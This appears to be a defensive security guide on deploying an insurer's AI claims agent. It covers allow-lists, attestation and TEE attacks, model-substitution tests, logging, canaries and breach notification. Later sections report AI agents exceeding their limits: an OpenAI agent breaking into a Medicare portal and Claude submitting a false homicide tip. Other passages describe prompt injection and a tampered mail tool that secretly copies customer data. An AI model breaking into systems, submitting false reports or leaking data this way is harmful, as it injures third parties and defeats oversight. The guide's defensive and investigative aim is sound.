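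The proxy also has to decrypt traffic to the price sites, because otherwise it could read only their hostnames and couldn't enforce the list of exact pages. The list can't replace the checks on each tool call. The mail service can deliver to any address, so the recipient rule is still needed to stop a misdirected reply. The hostname also doesn't guarantee that the model runs in the EU, so the insurer still needs the account policy that blocks global routing.

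Unusual claims require a looser list of allowed addresses. In its first phase, the two-phase agent may use one search service and open any page on about ten suppliers' sites. It could put a claimant's details in the address of a page it requests, but only the supplier would receive them, unless the site has a feature that passes them on. In the second phase, when the agent has access to the customer database, the proxy lets it reach only the model endpoint.

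The insurer should test the list from inside each component, after every update to the proxy or the agent:

- connect to a site that isn't on the list, by name and by numerical address
- look up a name in a domain the insurer owns, and check whether the lookup reaches its name server
- call the model with a key from a second test account
- open a test page that redirects to an unlisted site

All of these attempts should fail. Some legitimate requests will fail too, for instance when a supplier moves its price list to a new address. The claim then goes to a clerk, and an administrator updates the list of allowed addresses. The agent should not be able to add entries itself.

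## Checking that a provider does what it promises

The insurer's proxy can ensure that prompts go only to Amazon's endpoint, but it can't show what happens to them there. This table lists four kinds of evidence the insurer can get about that, from most to least reliant on the provider's word.

| Evidence | Location | Retention | Access | Model served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A promise | A promise | A promise | A promise |
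| Audit report | Whether controls worked, if the auditor examined them | The same | The same | The same |
| Customer's own tests | The address that answers | Nothing | Misuse of planted data, if someone acts on it | Statistical evidence, mainly for open models |
| Attestation | Nothing by itself | What the attested software does with data, if someone has read its code | Whether the hardware shuts out the operator's staff | The exact model, if the signed statement covers it |

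Unlike the other kinds of evidence, a contract gives the insurer a legal claim if the provider breaks it. But the contract doesn't show whether the provider keeps its promises, and sometimes the provider can't be sure either. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier–Stokes problem.

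An auditor can examine systems that customers never see, but only those within the agreed scope. For example, Apple publishes a SOC 3 report, which is an independent auditor's public summary of whether a company's controls worked throughout a period. Apple's report covers the provisioning system for its private AI service, but not the whole service.

Google hired the security company NCC Group to review a similar service, Private AI Compute. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 person-days of work by ten consultants, including 15 spent on the public report. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that isolates many of the servers. The consultants reviewed one saved version of the code that encrypts users' connections. Users can't tell from the report whether Google still runs the software the consultants examined.

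### Attestation step by step

Encryption protects a prompt on its way to the provider, but the model can only process decrypted text. On an ordinary server, the operating system, the hypervisor and any administrator with enough privileges can read that text in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates a program, or a whole virtual machine, so that even this privileged software can't read or change it. The operator can still switch the machine off.

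Isolation is of little use if the customer doesn't know which program is inside. Attestation answers that question, and Xie and colleagues describe how it works:

1. **Measurement.** The hardware computes a hash of the exact software image it has loaded.
2. **Binding.** The customer sends a random number, called a nonce. The isolated program adds it to the statement, along with the key or certificate it will use for the connection.
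3. **Signature.** The hardware signs the statement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. **Comparison.** The customer's software checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the value it expects. Anyone can calculate that value if the provider publishes the source code and a build process that always produces the same file.
5. **Connection.** The customer's software sends data only over a connection that uses the key in the statement.

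The nonce prevents the operator from presenting an old statement as new, according to Phala's *Attestation Report*. The key is meant to ensure that the statement describes the machine at the other end of the connection, but it has a known weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of binding a statement to a connection. None prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine after the client had verified a legitimate one. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, among other products.

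A matching measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that it is harmless, so someone still has to read it. The provider can make this easier with strict settings that the measurement also covers. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an agent and its model running in one attested virtual machine. The model's containers can't write to their main file system and keep temporary files only in memory, so no readable copies reach the host's disks. Reviewers still have to examine the trusted components and how they fit together.

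### AEGIS, a router its operator can't read

AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues presented in June 2026, applies attestation to routers, whose operators can normally read and alter everything that passes through. It puts only the code that handles readable text into a TEE. A small program on the customer's machine checks the attestation and sends nothing if the check fails. Some earlier attested routers let the customer check only after the router has received the prompt, which is too late to keep the prompt secret.

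The code inside the TEE forwards the request unchanged to a provider on a fixed list and returns the answer unchanged. The operator's ordinary software still handles logins, accounts and billing. That software can choose among the listed providers but can't add an address to the list. Xie and colleagues tried four kinds of router attack, including altering tool calls and stealing passwords. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS.

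The operator can still see:

- which customer key, account and provider each request uses
- the sizes of requests and responses
- when each part of a response passes through
- the number of tokens and whether the request succeeded

These details can reveal content. Researchers have previously reconstructed text from the size and timing of encrypted pieces of a response, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a router operator is better placed to do this than an outside eavesdropper. AEGIS doesn't yet disguise sizes or timing.

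The trusted code is 851 lines long, short enough for a customer to review. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, compared with 10,434 for the most similar open-source router. Xie and colleagues planted ten security faults in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. This suggests that a small program is practical to review, but it is little evidence of how well the agents would find a fault hidden by a skilled attacker.

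For a small request, AEGIS adds a median of 5.7 milliseconds, of which 3.7 come from simply relaying the request. The delay grows with size, to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request. If photographs made all six of the insurer's requests that large, a claim would take about 1.1 seconds longer.

AEGIS assumes that the provider and its model are honest. The provider doesn't have to change anything, but it proves nothing and receives the whole prompt in readable form. AEGIS also assumes that the TEE hardware is sound. The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so its users have to trust Amazon's attestation. The insurer already connects directly to Amazon, so AEGIS would add a component without giving it any new evidence about the provider.

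*Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) proposes an attested router that signs a record of the provider and model route it used for each request. This record would help a customer detect a router that quietly switched providers, but it can't show which model the provider ran.

### Private-inference services

Some companies now use TEEs for the model itself, which lets the provider offer evidence about its own machines.

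| Service | Who can use it | Who checks the attestation | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | People with Apple devices | The user's device | The server software |
| Google Private AI Compute | People using certain Google AI features | Google's own systems | Hashes of the server programs |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Business customers | Cohere's program on the customer's side, with Intel's service for Intel machines | Attestation reports; full source code planned |
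| Confidential machines on Google Cloud | Business customers | The customer's own software | Whatever the customer installs |

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* set the pattern in 2024. The service must use personal data only to answer the request, keep none of it afterwards, and prevent even Apple's staff from seeing it. Apple also promised to publish the software image of every production build. Willison (2024) considered this the most impressive part because it lets outside experts check that the data centre runs the software they have examined.

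In June 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Intel processors and Nvidia graphics chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple still controls the software and that Apple devices refuse any version the company has not approved. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of every Google machine in the service. It introduced the protections gradually during a summer preview, so early users did not have all of them. InfoQ (2026) notes that the companies have not disclosed which Google Cloud regions they use, so a user can know exactly which software handles a request without knowing which country it is handled in.

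Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) similarly promises that user data is unavailable to anyone else, "including Google". But according to Anderson and colleagues, one of Google's central systems checks the servers' attestation and authorises them, and the user's device trusts the result instead of checking the attestation itself. They concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data. In 2025, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation but had not yet done so.

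Private AI Compute's retention promise may also need a new review. In 2025, Google said the system discarded data when a session ended. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced a lasting memory that works across a user's devices. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, describes this memory as planned. NCC Group's review came before this change.

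Neither consumer service can run the insurer's agent. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, launched such a service for businesses in September 2026. Cohere's *Security Model* says the goal is that no party, including Cohere and the cloud company, can read prompts or responses during inference. Kerner found it unclear whether customers could verify every request or only the machine's start-up. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* explains that a program on the customer's side checks each new connection and refuses to connect if the check fails. The attestation status in Cohere's web app is only informational, so it doesn't protect a customer that bypasses the program.

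Cohere plans to publish the full serving software. Until it does, customers can confirm that the software matches an approved version, but outsiders can't read all of it to rule out hidden logging.

Other cloud companies offer similar tools. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service whose public policy lists the approved versions of the model, the system prompt and the software that runs the model. It also mentions Anthropic's published technical approach to private inference. Google Cloud customers can rent confidential machines with graphics processors and install a model themselves. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced free software that encrypts prompts as they travel from the customer's program to the TEE.

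### Attacks on the hardware

All these services rely on a chip's signature, and in 2025 three groups of attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, undermined trust in it. All three required physical access to the server. The first two worked only with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail affected current Intel and AMD technology. SecurityWeek reports that it also broke the attestation of Nvidia's graphics processors, which depends on the Intel and AMD chips. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged an Intel statement that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, even though its measurements were nonsensical.

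Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to resist physical attacks. AMD said it had no plans to provide mitigations, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, and nobody had found evidence of criminals using TEE.fail. The reply is consistent with *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which explains that TEEs protect against software attacks, so customers have to judge a server's physical surroundings separately. But cloud companies sell TEEs as protection from the cloud company itself, which controls the building. A customer can reasonably rely on TEEs against a curious administrator working remotely, but much less against a provider determined to read the data.

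Later work made physical attacks look more practical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with $159 of parts and one brief visit to an Intel server could make a malicious virtual machine pass as a trusted one. The paper lists data-centre staff, tampering during delivery, and access compelled by authorities as possible routes. Because authorities could compel access, a TEE would reduce the insurer's exposure to foreign disclosure orders but not remove it.

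Not all attacks need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's technology that would let a malicious hypervisor read a protected machine's memory or forge its attestation.

Apple's expanded service has some protection against a forged signature. For components that could leak user data, it requires attestation based on chips from at least two independent companies, so forging one company's signature should not be enough to pass. Having a third party verify the signatures, as Intel does for some Google Cloud customers, helps if the cloud company might lie about the result, but not if the forged signature is technically valid.

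### Testing which model answers

A provider can save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes, such as a smaller model from the same family, a model from another family or a modified version of the advertised one. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer can't prove which model wrote it. The customer has to collect many answers and test whether they could plausibly have come from the advertised model. The test can raise a false alarm about an honest provider or miss a real substitution.

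*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that requires the tester to run its own copy of the model. The tester ranks each of the provider's answers among the copy's answers to the same prompt. If both are the same model, the ranks should be spread evenly. The test detected a compressed version of Google's Gemma 2 model, which is harder to spot than a completely different model.

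An honest provider's settings can make it look as if the provider has substituted another model. A hidden system prompt or a different temperature (the setting that controls randomness) changes how likely the answers are under the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) observes that such settings shift the likelihood of all the answers, whereas a substitute model that handles a tenth of the requests affects only some of them. The paper's test therefore adjusts for temperature and looks for unusually unlikely answers.

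The researchers tried the test on 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest services that ran two open models. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent for each of these services. When a substitute answered 10 percent of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 setups. Rival tests that made the same allowance for honest settings had no power to detect it with 200 requests, about 20 of which would have gone to the substitute.

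These error rates make a single result weak evidence. At a 6.9 percent false-alarm rate, a customer who tested an honest provider every month would have a 58 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Requiring a second test to confirm each alarm would reduce the false-alarm rate to about 0.5 percent, but the chance of catching a real substitution could fall from 69 to 48 percent. These calculations assume the tests are independent.

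A dishonest provider can also defeat a test by recognising its requests and sending them to the genuine model. The insurer could make this harder by using fictitious claims that look like its normal traffic. A larger problem is that the insurer can't run a reference copy of Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. It could instead send the same fictitious claims to Anthropic's own interface and compare the answers with Amazon's. Any difference might come from a substituted model or only from different settings. If both companies served the same cheaper model, the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

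### What no method can show

No current method proves that nobody kept a copy of a customer's data. Attestation can show that one program doesn't store prompts, but the data may also pass through parts of the service that attestation doesn't cover. The largest such part is the provider in the case of AEGIS, and with an attested model it could be a search tool or support system that receives some of the same text. An auditor can look for copies only in the systems under review. Planted data, as with routers, exposes a copy only if someone uses it.

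Attestation also doesn't establish where a machine is, because the same software produces the same measurement in Amsterdam and in Virginia. The insurer has to rely on the contract, audits and the provider's own logs for the machine's location.

Customers also have to trust the hardware maker. In principle, a model could work on data that stays encrypted throughout, or several companies could share the calculation so that none sees the whole prompt. Anderson and colleagues explain that these techniques can handle simple tasks such as producing a digital signature, but running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation.

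For small household claims, the insurer can accept the contract, Amazon's audit reports and its region logs, because it has already limited what the prompts contain. It should check each audit report's scope and dates, and whether the audit covered the model service it uses. If the insurer hosts an open model itself for injury claims, it could use a confidential machine and check the attestation before sending each claim. It would build the software image itself, so it would know what software the measurement represents and which model it was using.

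## Logging, testing and responding to a leak

The insurer needs its own log to identify which customers a leak affected, because Amazon's audit reports and region logs won't show this. The log needs to be detailed enough to trace one customer's data from the database to every recipient.

### What to record

The outbound proxy and the credential broker should write the log, because a deceived agent could leave out a call or misreport it. They should save it where the agents can't change it. The entry for one reply might look like this:

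```
time        2026-12-03 10:14:22 UTC
claim       48213
agent       claims agent, version 3.2
action      send_reply
credential  token 7f3a, issued for this claim
recipient   code c91e; matches policyholder: yes
data used   customer 20771: name, address, account number
            price list 14
rule        Rule 2, allowed
result      accepted by mail service, 2,140 bytes
content     encrypted copy 9d02, delete after 120 days
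```

An entry for a model request also needs the model's name, the endpoint and the region that processed the request. An entry for a web request needs the full address and any redirects. The claim number links all these entries, so an investigator can put them in order.

The "data used" line lets the insurer look up everyone who received a particular customer's account number. Software can fill in this line from the labels on the database fields. For free text, the software can record only which documents the agent had read by then.

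With six model requests and five tool calls per claim, the insurer would log about 550,000 entries a year. At a kilobyte each, they would take up just over half a gigabyte, so the insurer has room to record every call.

### Keeping the log from becoming a second customer database

The agent resends its whole history with each request, so a log of full prompts could hold five copies of a customer's record for a single claim. The insurer should instead save each piece of content once, encrypted, and list in each log entry which pieces the request contained. Staff can then search the entries without opening the content. Opening the content should require approval from two people.

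The entries can also replace addresses and account numbers with a keyed hash, a code calculated from the value and a secret key. The same address always produces the same code, so an investigator can still search for it. An ordinary hash would not be enough, because a computer can quickly try all ten billion combinations of the ten digits in a Dutch account number. Passwords and tokens should never enter the log, even encrypted.

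If the insurer uses an agent to search its logs, that agent will read any injected text they contain. Anthropic therefore counts investigation tools among an attacker's possible targets. The search agent should have no way to send data out.

### Detecting a leak that looks like success

When an agent leaks data through a permitted tool, the log entry looks ordinary because the credential was valid, the rule allowed the call and the mail service accepted the message. The insurer therefore needs ways to detect a leak that don't depend on an error appearing in the log.

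**Canaries** are planted records or credentials that no legitimate task uses, so any use of one is suspicious. Suppose a thief copies 300 records at random from a database of 500,000 customers. The chance of copying at least one fictitious customer is about 26 percent if the database contains 500 of them, and about 95 percent if it contains 5,000. But an attacker who asks for particular customers may never retrieve a fictitious one.

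**Volume limits** catch fast theft but can miss slow theft. The insurer's agents look up about 25 customers an hour, and the broker refuses more than 50. An alarm set for more than 40 lookups an hour would go off by chance about four times a year if claims arrived independently, and more often after a storm. A thief who added ten lookups an hour would usually stay below the alarm threshold and could copy 300 records in 30 working hours. Counting lookups per claim is a stricter check because a routine claim needs only one.

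**Comparing records** can expose a tool that does more than the agent asked. The insurer can check the proxy's log for destinations that aren't in its inventory. It can also compare the recipients in the broker's log with those in the mail service's log, which would have exposed postmark-mcp's hidden copies.

**Inspecting tool results** before the model reads them can stop an injection before it causes a leak. In Claude Code and Cowork, a proxy can pass each result to a small, fast model for this check. Anthropic considers the check worth the delay but acknowledges that it isn't perfect. The check also can't help when a tool leaks data without any hostile text reaching the model.

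### How well log searches work

Few published detection rates apply to leaks through permitted tool calls. The rates for Claude Code's auto mode instead measure how often it catches overeager actions, and those for anomaly scores measure how often they catch altered tool calls.

A search of transcripts after the fact can miss break-ins by AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. To publish quickly, it had relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a set of transcripts of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January.

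Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This result is encouraging, though a method that misses half of all incidents would still find all four about 6 percent of the time.

The first search failed because it left out sessions that turned out to have internet access. The insurer can avoid this by selecting sessions from the proxy's record of connections rather than from a list of agents that were supposed to have access.

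### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents presented to the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, Australian time. It exploited a flaw in the public reporting page and retrieved parts of internal program files and settings, among other data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had obtained patient records, personal information or credentials.

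OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. It e-mailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public that staff checked once a day, and they saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agency first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

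The break-in thus went unnoticed for up to eight weeks, and OpenAI then took another four weeks to report it. The company wanted to finish its investigation first, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). An alert during the run could have shortened the first delay. To shorten the second, a deployer needs a named security contact at each organisation it deals with, and should phone if nobody answers the e-mail.

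### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, and Claude used its form to submit a made-up tip about seeing a suspect. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude submitted it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

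Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, log in to sites, type in personal details or send anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), however, it had not banned the use of forms in general. A proxy that allowed only read requests would have blocked most forms regardless of the instructions.

Anthropic has also built a classifier that monitors evaluations as they run. If a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. In Philadelphia, however, Claude was supposed to have internet access, so such a classifier might not have reacted.

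Both cases affect how long the insurer should keep its logs. The organisations concerned learned of the events after about twelve weeks, so a log kept for only 30 days would have been useless. Keeping content for 120 days would cover such a delay. The insurer could keep entries without content for a year, which would also cover the seven months Anthropic took to find its January incident. Coded entries are still personal data under the GDPR, so they need a deletion date too.

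### Tests with harmless markers

The insurer can test its log and alarms by using fictitious customers as markers, with names and account numbers that appear nowhere else. Every address in the tests should belong to the insurer.

1. Process a claim from a marked customer, then search all the logs for the marker. Every place where it appears should be in the inventory.
2. Have a test tool send an extra copy of a reply to a second mailbox. The comparison of mail logs should reveal it.
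3. Look up a canary record, and measure how long it takes for a person to receive the alert.
4. Put a harmless request in a test e-mail, such as asking for a particular word in the reply. If the word appears, outside text has influenced the agent.
5. Give staff a marker and ask them to list everyone who received it, without telling them the answer.

Searching for the exact marker will miss data that the agent has translated, encoded or sent one letter at a time, so the tests should include altered copies. The tests also let the insurer measure its own detection rate. Even if it detects all 50 planted leaks, the true miss rate could be almost 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

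### Who must be notified, and when

A deployer in the EU may have several duties at once.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Who must be told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority | 72 hours after the deployer becomes aware |
| GDPR | A breach likely to put people at high risk | The people affected | Without undue delay |
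| Digital Operational Resilience Act | A major incident at a financial company | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| NIS2 Directive | A significant incident at a company in another essential sector | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |

The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach includes nights and weekends, but a deployer that doesn't yet know everything can report in stages. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches, so deployers should check which rule applies.

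The GDPR requires a supplier that processes data for the deployer to report a breach to the deployer "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in hours. The insurer should therefore set one in its contracts, such as 24 hours.

Model developers have separate duties. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes a White House requirement that AI companies disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The requirement followed Anthropic's disclosure of several incidents, including 20 visa applications that a model had submitted through a US government form. The White House specified no penalties. A report by Anthropic under this requirement would not fulfil the insurer's duties to Dutch authorities and customers.

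### A leak of 300 customer records

Suppose a tampered package gets through the insurer's review and into its mail tool. The package behaves normally in tests. Starting Monday at 9:00, it adds a hidden recipient to every reply after the policy check has approved the call. Each reply contains a customer's name, address, account number and claim.

No canary is touched, each claim makes one lookup, and the proxy sees no new destination. On Tuesday at 13:00, the insurer compares Monday's mail log with the broker's log and finds two recipients for each of 200 replies. Another 100 have gone out that morning. The insurer then takes these steps:

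1. **Cut the outbound route.** It blocks the mail tool's connection to the mail service. It leaves the machine running but isolated, because its memory may contain evidence. Clerks send urgent replies from a separate system.
2. **Revoke tokens.** It cancels the mail tool's token and any other credential the package could have read, including refresh tokens. It issues new ones only to a clean copy of the tool, or the package could steal them too.
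3. **Preserve logs.** It suspends automatic deletion, copies the logs and the package to storage that nobody can alter, and asks its mail supplier to keep its records. The log entries identify the 300 customers.
4. **Ask each recipient for deletion.** It asks the company that hosts the hidden mailbox to close it, save the access records and delete the messages. The company may insist on a court order. Even if it agrees, the thief may have copies, so the insurer treats the data as exposed.
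5. **Notify.** At 15:00, it classifies the incident as major, because someone has maliciously gained access to a system that supports claims handling. It must therefore notify De Nederlandsche Bank, which supervises Dutch insurers, by 19:00. The data protection authority must hear by 13:00 on Friday.

The stolen account numbers and claim details would help a fraudster pose as the insurer, so the insurer should warn all 300 customers without waiting for the investigation to end. The insurer should tell them what leaked and how to recognise a false payment request, and give them a phone number. It must also send De Nederlandsche Bank an update within 72 hours of the first notice and a final report within a month of the last update.

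Before reconnecting the mail tool, the insurer should arrange to receive the mail log every hour instead of once a day. With hourly logs and 25 replies an hour, the same package would have exposed about 25 to 50 customers before the comparison detected it.
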